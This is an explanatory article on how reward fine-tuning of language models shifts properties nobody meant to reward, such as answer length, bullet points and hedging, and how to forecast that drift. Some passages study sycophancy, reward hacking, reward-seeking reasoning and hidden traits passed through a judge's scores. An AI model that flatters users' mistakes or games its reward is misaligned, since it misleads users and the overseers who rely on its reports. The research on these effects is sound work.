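# Which Unrewarded Output Properties Drift When Language Models Are Fine-Tuned Against a Reward

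## How reward fine-tuning works and what it leaves unspecified

Reward fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. It helped turn text predictors into chat assistants, and since 2024 it has also produced models that reason at length through mathematics and code. Whatever the score is meant to measure, every response also has a length, layout, tone and degree of confidence, and these often change during training even though nobody intended them to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, over-apologising and needless refusals among the familiar signs of excess in early chat models.

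### The training pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on large amounts of web text produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave the name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and gambling law, and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences.

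The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model to predict examples of good responses token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. The later stages usually start from the resulting model. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, whose 2022 paper became the standard account of the method.

The next step is to collect comparisons. An annotator sees two or more responses to the same prompt and marks which is better. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. Annotators judge whole responses, so each choice reflects their reaction to everything in the response, including its accuracy, politeness and use of bullet points, and the label doesn't record which of these decided the choice.

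Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Annotators are expected to choose equally often between two responses with equal scores. If one response scores 1 point higher, they are expected to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss depends only on score differences, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

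In the last step the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to fresh prompts, and an algorithm changes its weights to raise their scores. Left to itself this process can wander into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers usually add a charge for moving away from the starting model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the objective is to maximise, on average over prompts,

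E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)), with y drawn from π

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses from the policy, measured in nats. A response that the policy has made twice as likely as before counts as about 0.69 nats in that average each time it is sampled. The coefficient β scales the KL penalty, so a smaller β leaves the optimiser freer to increase reward. The penalty depends on how far probabilities have moved, not on which properties of the text changed as a result. How much drift it prevents in practice has to be measured.

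This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal policy is the starting model with every response reweighted by its score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse of the quantity it usually denotes, so a larger β in that paper means stronger optimisation.

### Ways of pursuing the reward

Several algorithms approximate that solution or avoid computing it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than a second network, the value function, predicted. To limit each step, PPO stops a sampled token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a set margin in the intended direction.

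Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

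Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparison pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Each step widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response, measured relative to the starting model.

Best-of-N draws N responses from a model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. A larger N optimises the reward more strongly. Researchers often use best-of-N to see which responses a reward scores highly, because there is no training run to go wrong.

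For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a mechanical check. Lambert describes a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, sometimes with partial credit for passing some of them. These verifiable rewards don't reflect annotators' tastes, but they are much narrower than a reward model, since checking only the final number leaves the rest of the response unscored.

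Current recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, whose recipe is openly documented, was trained on about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Several 2026 models were each distilled from separate specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. A difference between the pretrained and released models may therefore come from any of several stages, and attributing it to a reward requires measurements before and after the stage that used that reward.

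### Unrewarded properties, drift and over-optimisation

An unrewarded property is a measurable feature of responses that the designers did not mean the reward to raise or lower. Let g(x, y) measure it, for example as a count of tokens, or as 1 if the response contains a bulleted list and 0 if it does not. Drift is then the change in its average on the same prompts:

drift = average of g under the fine-tuned model − average of g under the starting model

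Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model with PPO on a question-answering dataset, and its average output grew from 100 tokens to 230, a drift of 130 tokens. It matters that the prompts are the same before and after training, because different questions can lengthen answers even if the model hasn't changed.

A property is "unrewarded" here if the designers did not intend to reward it. It can still raise the score, because the reward model learns from annotators' choices, which can reflect preferences that appear in no guideline. For example, a team may ask for helpfulness, never mention length, and end up with a reward model that scores longer answers higher. Verifiable rewards make this less likely. Shapira and colleagues argue that when such a reward favours unwanted behaviour, the problem is best understood as a fault in the specification, since a correct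 check should separate good outcomes from bad ones.

Drift differs from over-optimisation, which means raising the measured reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment on over-optimisation by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other. Drift can occur without such a turning point. Answers can grow longer from the first update while their quality is still rising, and some of the extra length may be part of the improvement.

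### Three routes to drift

Why a trait becomes more common during training has mostly been a subject of qualitative argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal decomposition of the training pressures involved, so that researchers can measure them. A coarser division into three routes goes a long way, and one prompt is enough to show it. Someone has a train at 17:40 and a 25-minute walk to the station, and asks when to leave. Consider three answers:

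- Bare: "Leave by 17:15."
- Cheerful: "Great question! You should leave by 17:15 to catch your train. Safe travels!"
- Detailed: "Leave by 17:15, or by 17:05 if you still need to buy a ticket."

The reward model may score the property itself. The cheerful answer contains the same advice as the bare one, so if it scores higher, the greeting or the extra words must be the reason. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose annotators pick the cheerful answer over the bare one 55% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose also that the starting model gives only these two answers, and gives the cheerful one 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the cheerful answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.04, the coefficient that Singhal and colleagues used in their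 standard runs, its share would rise to 94%. Real runs only approximate the exact solution, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

A property can also increase because it accompanies something the reward is meant to favour. The detailed answer is longer than the bare one because it includes a useful warning about tickets. A reward model that gives no credit for length itself could still score the detailed answer higher for the warning, and a policy that learns to add such warnings will write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that longer answers may be more informative.

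Direct scoring and accompaniment look alike because both produce a reward gap, meaning that responses with the property earn more on average than responses to the same prompt without it. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, the covariance between property and reward in the starting model's own samples gives the direction of drift in either case. The difference matters when someone wants to undo the drift. The traveller loses nothing if "Great question!" is removed, but a blunt penalty on length may remove the advice about tickets along with the padding. The natural way to tell the cases apart is to edit a response so that only one property changes, then score both versions.

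The remaining route requires no difference in reward. If the reward model is replaced with a check that searches the response for "17:15", all three answers earn 1. The exact solution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of the three satisfies the objective equally well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a sequence of models can move arbitrarily far from human language use without its reward ever falling. Such a reward permits this drift, but something else has to cause it.

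Sampling luck is one possible cause of drift. Suppose GRPO draws eight answers to the train question, six right and two wrong, and both wrong ones happen to open with "Great question!". Each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −1.73 and each right one about +0.58, so the update makes the greeting less likely even though it had nothing to do with the mistakes. Another batch might make the greeting more likely, but these chance effects may not cancel out. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for the change in a response's probability. The systematic part of the change is proportional to the response's current probability, and the rest is noise from the random choice of prompts and responses in each batch. If early bad luck makes a wording rare, it will appear in fewer later batches and have fewer chances to recover.

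The same equation has a term that links responses to different prompts, because all responses depend on the same weights. If the training set also contains hard mathematics problems that the model gets right more often when its working is long, the update that lengthens those solutions may also lengthen the reply about the train.

The optimiser can also introduce its own bias. In the common form of GRPO, the objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalised less than each token in a short one. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, the rejected one by more. Lambert reports a conjecture that the freed probability goes to behaviour absent from the training pairs. Nobody has established how much this matters in practice.

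These causes differ in how repeatable they are. An optimiser's treatment of length, or a reward model's tendency to score responses with greetings higher, affects every run that uses it. Sampling luck varies between runs, and Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs from the same starting model, on the same dataset, developed distinct linguistic patterns.

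## Forecasting the direction of drift before training

Before training, a team can estimate which way a property will move using only samples from the starting model and their reward scores. Shapira and colleagues proved the underlying result while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the result applies to any measurable property.

### The covariance rule

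The ideal policy reweights each of the starting model's responses by w = e^(r/β). Take a single prompt and write E₀ for an average over the starting model's responses to it. The average of a property g under the ideal policy is then

E₀[g·w] / E₀[w]

Subtracting the starting average, E₀[g], leaves the drift:

drift = (E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w]

The weights are all positive, so the drift has the same sign as the covariance. A property increases exactly when responses with more of it tend to have larger weights. This holds for any β and any bounded measure, including token counts.

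For a yes/no property, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have it. Let m₁ be the average weight of those responses and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The formula becomes

drift = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w]

Suppose the starting model uses bullet points in 30% of its answers to a prompt, and every bulleted answer scores 0.5 points more than every plain one. Only score differences matter, so we can set the scores to 0.5 for bulleted answers and 0 for plain ones. If β is 1, the weights are about 1.65 and 1, and their average across the starting model's answers is about 1.19. The drift is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 0.11, which raises the share of bulleted answers from 30% to 41%.

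When β is large compared with the spread of scores, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the rule simplifies to a first-order estimate:

drift ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β = p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

This version needs only the average reward of each group, and its direction depends only on the sign of the reward gap. For the bullet points it gives 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105, or a share of 40.5%. The estimate gets worse as optimisation gets stronger:

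| β | First-order estimate of bulleted share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 135% | 98% |

The last estimate is impossible as a share, though it still has the right direction.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model shows the property in half of its answers, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. With the same gap of 0.5 and β at 1, a habit found in 2% of answers would rise only to about 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user suggests has little room to become more sycophantic.

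All of this applies to each prompt separately, and pooling the prompts can give the wrong answer. Suppose the overall 30% arises because the model always uses bullets on three prompts in ten and never on the others. Then p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt, and the ideal policy uses bullets as often as before, however much the reward favours them. Pooling can also produce a false gap. If responses to recipe requests tend to have bullets and also score highly, bullets will look rewarded even when a bulleted recipe scores no higher than a plain one for the same dish.

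The forecast for a set of prompts is the average of their covariances, which can differ in sign from the average gap. Suppose a model uses bullets in half its answers to one prompt, where the gap is −0.2, and in 5% of its answers to another, where the gap is +0.6. The average gap is +0.2, but the covariances are −0.05 and about +0.03. Their average is negative, so bullets become rarer overall under weak optimisation.

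### When strong optimisation reverses the sign

Exponential weights grow very quickly with the score, so a few exceptional responses can outweigh all the others. If bulleted answers still start at 30%, but 99% of them score 0.2 below the plain answers and the other 1% score 2 points above, the reward gap is −0.178. With β at 1, the share of bulleted answers falls to 27%, consistent with the negative gap. With β at 0.25, it rises to 93%, because each of the rare high scorers has a weight of nearly 3,000. The share rises only when β is below about 0.59.

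Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind. They also show that real reward models' scores for agreeing and correcting responses can be skewed differently, so the same problem could arise in practice. A gap in average reward can therefore be used to forecast drift under weak optimisation, but a forecast for strong optimisation also requires checking the upper tail of the scores.

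Best-of-N obeys a similar rule, with ranks in place of exponentials. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than y. If no scores tie,

drift under best-of-N = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

When N is 4, a response at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely, and one at the median becomes half as likely. In the original bullet-point example the scores do tie, so it's easier to count directly. The returned answer lacks bullets only if all four draws lack them, which happens 0.7⁴ or 24% of the time. Best-of-4 therefore returns a bulleted answer 76% of the time, the same as the ideal policy at β = 0.25.

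That match depends on the numbers in the example, and there is no fixed conversion between N and β. Best-of-N ignores the size of score differences, so a gap of 0.01 would also have produced 76%. Suppose instead that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are still 0.5 apart. The ideal policy's shares don't change, because the extra spread multiplies both groups' average weights by the same amount. The best-of-4 share drops to about 41%, because many plain answers now outscore bulleted ones.

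Best-of-N sampling with a small N can predict the wrong direction of drift. In the example with rare high scorers, best-of-4 cuts the bulleted share to 2%, and the share doesn't rise back above 30% until N reaches about 119. A team that tested this reward with best-of-4 would see bullets nearly disappear, even though bulleted outputs would dominate after training at β = 0.25.

### How biased comparisons create the gap

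In this theory optimisation amplifies a reward gap but can't create one, so for a learned reward the gap has to come from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one response has the property and the other lacks it. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer the response with the property. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds of that preference:

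B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

If annotators' choices fit the formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the reward gap equals B. At a gap of 0.5, annotators choose the bulleted answer about 62% of the time, a mild preference that few people would notice in their own choices.

Bulleted answers can win most comparisons with plain ones even when the gap, B, is negative. Suppose annotators prefer a bulleted answer to a plain one 60% of the time for nine in ten bulleted answers, but the remaining tenth are so badly broken up that they win only 1% of the time. Bulleted answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 because the heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins on the log-odds scale.

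When each pair in a preference dataset has a single label, an auditor can count how often bulleted answers win, but cannot tell a few near-certain losses from many close comparisons. Scoring responses with the finished reward model avoids this problem because it measures the gap in reward that training will use.

Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For that case Shapira and colleagues prove a lower bound:

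reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error, in probability, on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and B is 0.5, the gap is at least 0.28 when the average error is 2 percentage points. When the error is 5 points, the gap may still be positive, but this is not guaranteed.

The paper also conjectures that annotators may favour agreement because they find it supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's mistake, which is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, having someone else label the responses should shrink the gap. The experiments don't test this.

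### Testing the sign on real reward models

The paper's main experiment used factual questions from benchmarks including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

Publicly available reward models scored 128 responses to each prompt, 64 generated under system instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer and similar across benchmarks and reward-model architectures.

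They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. On the full set of prompts, a model tuned with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its starting model did.

Some of this success was guaranteed. Best-of-N picks whatever the reward model scores highest, so a reward model that favours agreement on a prompt will tend to select agreement there. But the experiment was a harder test than that, because the gaps came from responses that one model was instructed to write, and they still predicted the direction for another model's ordinary samples. The mean gap also kept predicting the direction as N grew, so rare high-scoring responses did not reverse it for either group as a whole.

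The PPO result is weaker evidence for the rule because it is a single comparison on all the prompts together. Agreement increased overall even though only a minority of prompts had a positive gap, so counting positive gaps is not enough. This can happen if those prompts had larger gaps or if the starting model was more evenly split on them. A balanced set of 64 and 64 can't determine the cause, because it doesn't show how often the starting model agrees without being instructed to.

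### A forecasting procedure

The theory and the sign test translate into a routine that costs far less than a training run:

1. List the properties before looking at any scores. Include those likely to move and those that would do harm if they did. Reading the best-of-N winners for a few dozen prompts is a good way to find properties that nobody thought of, but test these on fresh samples. Among 40 properties with no true gap, about two will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

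2. Build a detector for each property and compare it with human labels. A few lines of code can count tokens or find bullets. Agreement or hedging needs something more, such as a language model acting as judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Random errors shrink the measured gap. If a detector misses 10% of bulleted answers and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones, the gap of 0.5 in the running example appears as about 0.37. Errors related to the reward are worse. A flattery classifier that fires more often on long answers will attribute to flattery a gap that belongs to length.

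3. Sample many responses to each prompt from the starting model, with prompts like those in training and the same sampling settings. In the example of the sign reversal, the rare high scorers make up 0.3% of all responses, so a set of 64 has an 83% chance of containing none. For properties that rarely occur on their own, instruct the model to produce them, as in the sign test. That gives a usable gap, but the share p must still come from ordinary samples.

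4. Score every response with the exact reward that training will maximise, including any extra terms.

5. Compute the covariance within each prompt, then average over prompts. For error bars, resample whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If scores vary by about 1 point within each group, 64 responses in each give one prompt's gap a standard error of 0.18. A gap of 0.1 is invisible at that level but easy to detect across 500 prompts, unless the gap itself varies a great deal from prompt to prompt.

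6. For a planned β, estimate the property's new average directly by weighting each sampled response by e^(r/β). Check how many responses are doing the work. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a set of 128 responses is worth about 47 equally weighted ones at β = 1 and only about two at β = 0.5. Beyond that point the samples support a forecast for early training and little else.

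7. Record the forecast as up, down or unclear, and repeat the measurement on checkpoints saved during training.

Sampling shows that a property will drift, but not whether the reward model scores the property itself. Edited pairs can show whether it does. They are most useful when the team is choosing a remedy, such as the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive from the same theory.

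The repeat measurements are justified because, as 1/β increases, the ideal policy's average for a property changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the property and the reward under the policy at that point. In the bullet-point example, the gap stays at 0.5, so the share rises fastest when half the answers have bullets and more slowly after that. In the example with rare high-scoring answers, the covariance starts negative and turns positive as those answers become common. Measuring at a checkpoint would reveal this change while there was still time to stop training.

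It is less clear how early in training a checkpoint can predict drift. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined 8 models and 7 training algorithms and found that one dominant direction in the weight changes accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. The weights moved along this direction almost linearly, so a short early stretch of training could predict the final update. Those results concern reasoning scores, however, and how often a model hedges or uses lists may not change linearly even when the weights do.

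*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how a judge's hidden traits pass into a student model through the judge's scores. In one condition with a Qwen model, a measure of the training signal's alignment with the trait fell from +0.26 to −0.38 during the run in all four logged pairs of runs, yet the student still acquired the trait each time. A single mid-run reading would have been misleading there, so it is better to track the measurement over several checkpoints, along with the property itself.

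### Measuring the pressures during training

The equation from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* follows real training more closely than the ideal policy does. Without its noise terms, it gives the change in a response's probability at each step as

Δπ(y|x) = η · π(y|x) · f(x, y)

where η is the learning rate and f is the response's growth rate. Every response in the training batch contributes to f, according to its advantage and to how strongly an update on it also moves the response in question. The paper calls these dynamics replicator-like, after the equations biologists use for competing types in a population.

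Adding up these changes over all responses gives the covariance rule again, with growth rate in place of reward:

Δ(average of g) = η · Cov(g, f)

Samples scored before training capture the reward but miss the part of f that comes from other prompts.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere developed the Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) framework to try to measure such pressures in actual training runs. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, where knowing which pressure is responsible would let developers treat the cause.

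The covariance rule predicts drift from a frozen model, while TSD explains changes in a model as it is trained. The difference matters if, for example, a team's chat answers grow longer during a run that combines a reward model for conversation with verifiable rewards for mathematics. If the reward model favors longer answers, the team should correct it. If training on the mathematics problems is lengthening the chat answers through the shared weights, correcting the reward model will have little effect. Samples taken before training can show whether the conversational reward differs between longer and shorter answers, but the team needs measurements from the run to determine how much each cause contributed to the growth.

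The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that diversity favours general tendencies because training reinforces them in every environment where they earn reward, while a habit suited to one environment doesn't help in the next.

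For everyday properties, this suggests looking for small reward gaps that recur across many tasks. A slight reward in every environment for restating the question could matter more than a large reward in one environment for using tables. This extrapolates from a theory about reward-seeking, and nobody has shown that it holds for style.

### Properties that compete for room

An older result predicts that properties a reward leaves out will decline. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) represent the world as a list of attributes that a person values, and the person gives an optimiser a proxy objective that includes only some of them. Every attribute uses up a limited resource. Under these assumptions, if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resource still spent on it could have raised an attribute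 in the proxy. They also give conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

The covariance rule allows an unrewarded property to rise, fall or stay the same. The two theories are consistent once the shared resource is specified. Suppose an answer may have at most 200 tokens and the reward counts the facts in it. If the starting model's answers already reach the limit, those with more caveats have less room for facts and score lower. The covariance between caveats and reward is then negative, and both theories predict that caveats will disappear.

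A forecast from the starting samples can be right early in training and wrong by the end if the starting model's answers are short. Careful answers may then contain more facts and more caveats, which makes the covariance positive. Caveats would increase at first, then decline once answers reached the length limit and facts and caveats began to compete for space. Forecasts for properties that take effort or space should therefore consider what will happen when the policy reaches a length limit or another ceiling.

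The theorem predicts little about properties that take up almost no room, such as exclamation marks. The argument gives no reason to expect their frequency to fall towards zero.

### What the forecasts miss

The exact solution can only reweight responses that the starting model already gives, so a property with zero probability stays at zero. A rare property may not appear in the samples. If 128 responses contain no example, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. But a response type that occurs once in a thousand answers and scores 2 points higher than the rest would make up 75% of the ideal policy's answers at β = 0.25.

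A real run may never find the behaviour that the rule predicts, because training only reinforces responses that it samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* stresses that exploration determines which behaviours the reward evaluates. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score) that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates rich-get-richer dynamics, which make the starting probabilities matter even more. The rule can therefore overestimate rare behaviours that the run never samples, and miss those that the forecaster never sampled.

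Training may also assemble new behaviours. To check this, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so that they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded only correct final answers. They could audit every step the model wrote and compare its later procedures with those it had started with. Text from ordinary language models is much harder to trace in this way, and the absence of a behaviour from the starting samples is weak evidence that a long run won't produce it.

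Forecasts also become less reliable away from the training prompts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments unlike the training ones. Salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised. A reward gap measured on coding prompts is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether a habit will carry over to medical questions. The surest check is to include medical questions among the prompts measured at each checkpoint.

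Drift in hidden traits is especially hard to forecast. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tested several quantities measured on the starting policy, including a covariance, and none ranked the nine conditions by how strongly the judge's trait reached the student. Nine conditions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result also concerns the size of the effect, which is harder to forecast than its direction. The covariance rule also cannot forecast drift that occurs without a reward gap, such as the drift in reasoning text that Sullivan and Koller studied.

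The rule also assumes that one reward acts on one model until training ends. *The behavioral selection model* points out that developers inspect checkpoints, discard runs they dislike and alter the training mix. A property that the reward favours may be missing from the released model because someone noticed it and retrained the model. A forecast is therefore better tested against the checkpoint at the end of the stage that used the scored reward, before anyone intervened, than against the released model alone.

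## Response length

Answers usually grow longer when developers train a chat model against a reward model for helpfulness. Researchers had noticed this by 2020 but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues tested that explanation in 2023 and found that the reward model was the main cause.

### How much of the reward gain is length

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" used PPO to train Llama-7B models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, each against a reward model fitted to one of three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long-form answers. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, written by a model given one prompt designed to produce a better reply and another designed to produce a worse one.

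*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* separates the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into 20-token length bands and comparing the average reward in each band before and after PPO. If training had only made answers longer, the average reward within each band would have stayed the same.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain within bands | Share not due to length |
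|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Stack probably has the highest share because its answers were already near the length limit. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length band. When the KL coefficient was raised from 0.04 to 0.12, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%.

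The band method counts everything that comes with length as length, including useful content. For example, one WebGPT question was which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it gave a longer and better answer, correctly choosing iron and aluminium nails, but most of that answer was several sentences of padding about glass, salt and sand.

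Singhal and colleagues then dropped the learned reward and trained on length alone. The score was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target of 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of OpenAI models compared the outputs with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons and ordinary PPO won 58%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

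Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. The longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's averaged 118. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy won 53%. The paper's hypothesis is that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with description. Whether or not this is right, a win rate of 58% is poor evidence that a policy has learned anything from a reward model beyond length.

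### What the interventions cost

The team tried to stop responses from getting longer at almost every stage of the pipeline. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens, then the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash marks a run with no usable result, usually because the reward failed to rise.

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
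| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled by running mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty added to the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Over-long outputs left out of updates | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Answers to other prompts added as losers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
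| Only low-confidence comparisons kept | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of these interventions worked on all three datasets. Rescaling the rewards removed most of the length growth on WebGPT with almost no loss in win rate, but on RLCD it lowered the win rate by nine points. Tripling the KL coefficient lowered the win rate on all three datasets and didn't shorten RLCD answers at all. The best result came from balancing the data by length, after which the Stack model wrote shorter answers than it had before PPO and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

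The preference data favour longer answers only mildly. The longer answer won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most comparisons, and that their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

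Those correlations were measured within prompts, as the covariance rule requires, so the study also tests the rule. Across the 11 usable runs with ordinary or modified reward models, the sign of the correlation always matched the direction of the length change. Ten of the 11 correlations were positive, so the informative case is balanced Stack, where the correlation was −0.09 and length fell. A separate reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, and training on it didn't lengthen answers. The size of the correlation predicted the size of the drift poorly. On WebGPT, answers grew by 130 tokens in a run with a correlation of 0.72, but by only 41 in a run with a correlation of 0.67.

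### Newer reward models and DPO

Responses can still grow longer under better reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a 2025 reward model from the Skywork series. Its answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. In a second run, they scaled down the reward for answers that were long compared with others in their group. That model scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require the extra length. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO without this scaling made answers on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, 2.7 times as long, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

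Answers also lengthen under DPO. On the three datasets above, Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248, and from 59 to 68. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used data in which the chosen answers were barely longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, and 38 against 35 for summaries). The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

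A smaller β gave longer answers, as expected, because it anchors the model less strongly to its starting point. However, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length. When they added a length term to the loss, models trained with a small β did not write longer answers than ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, even though they had moved further from the starting model, and they had higher win rates. A team therefore can't infer from a modest KL divergence that length has stayed the same.

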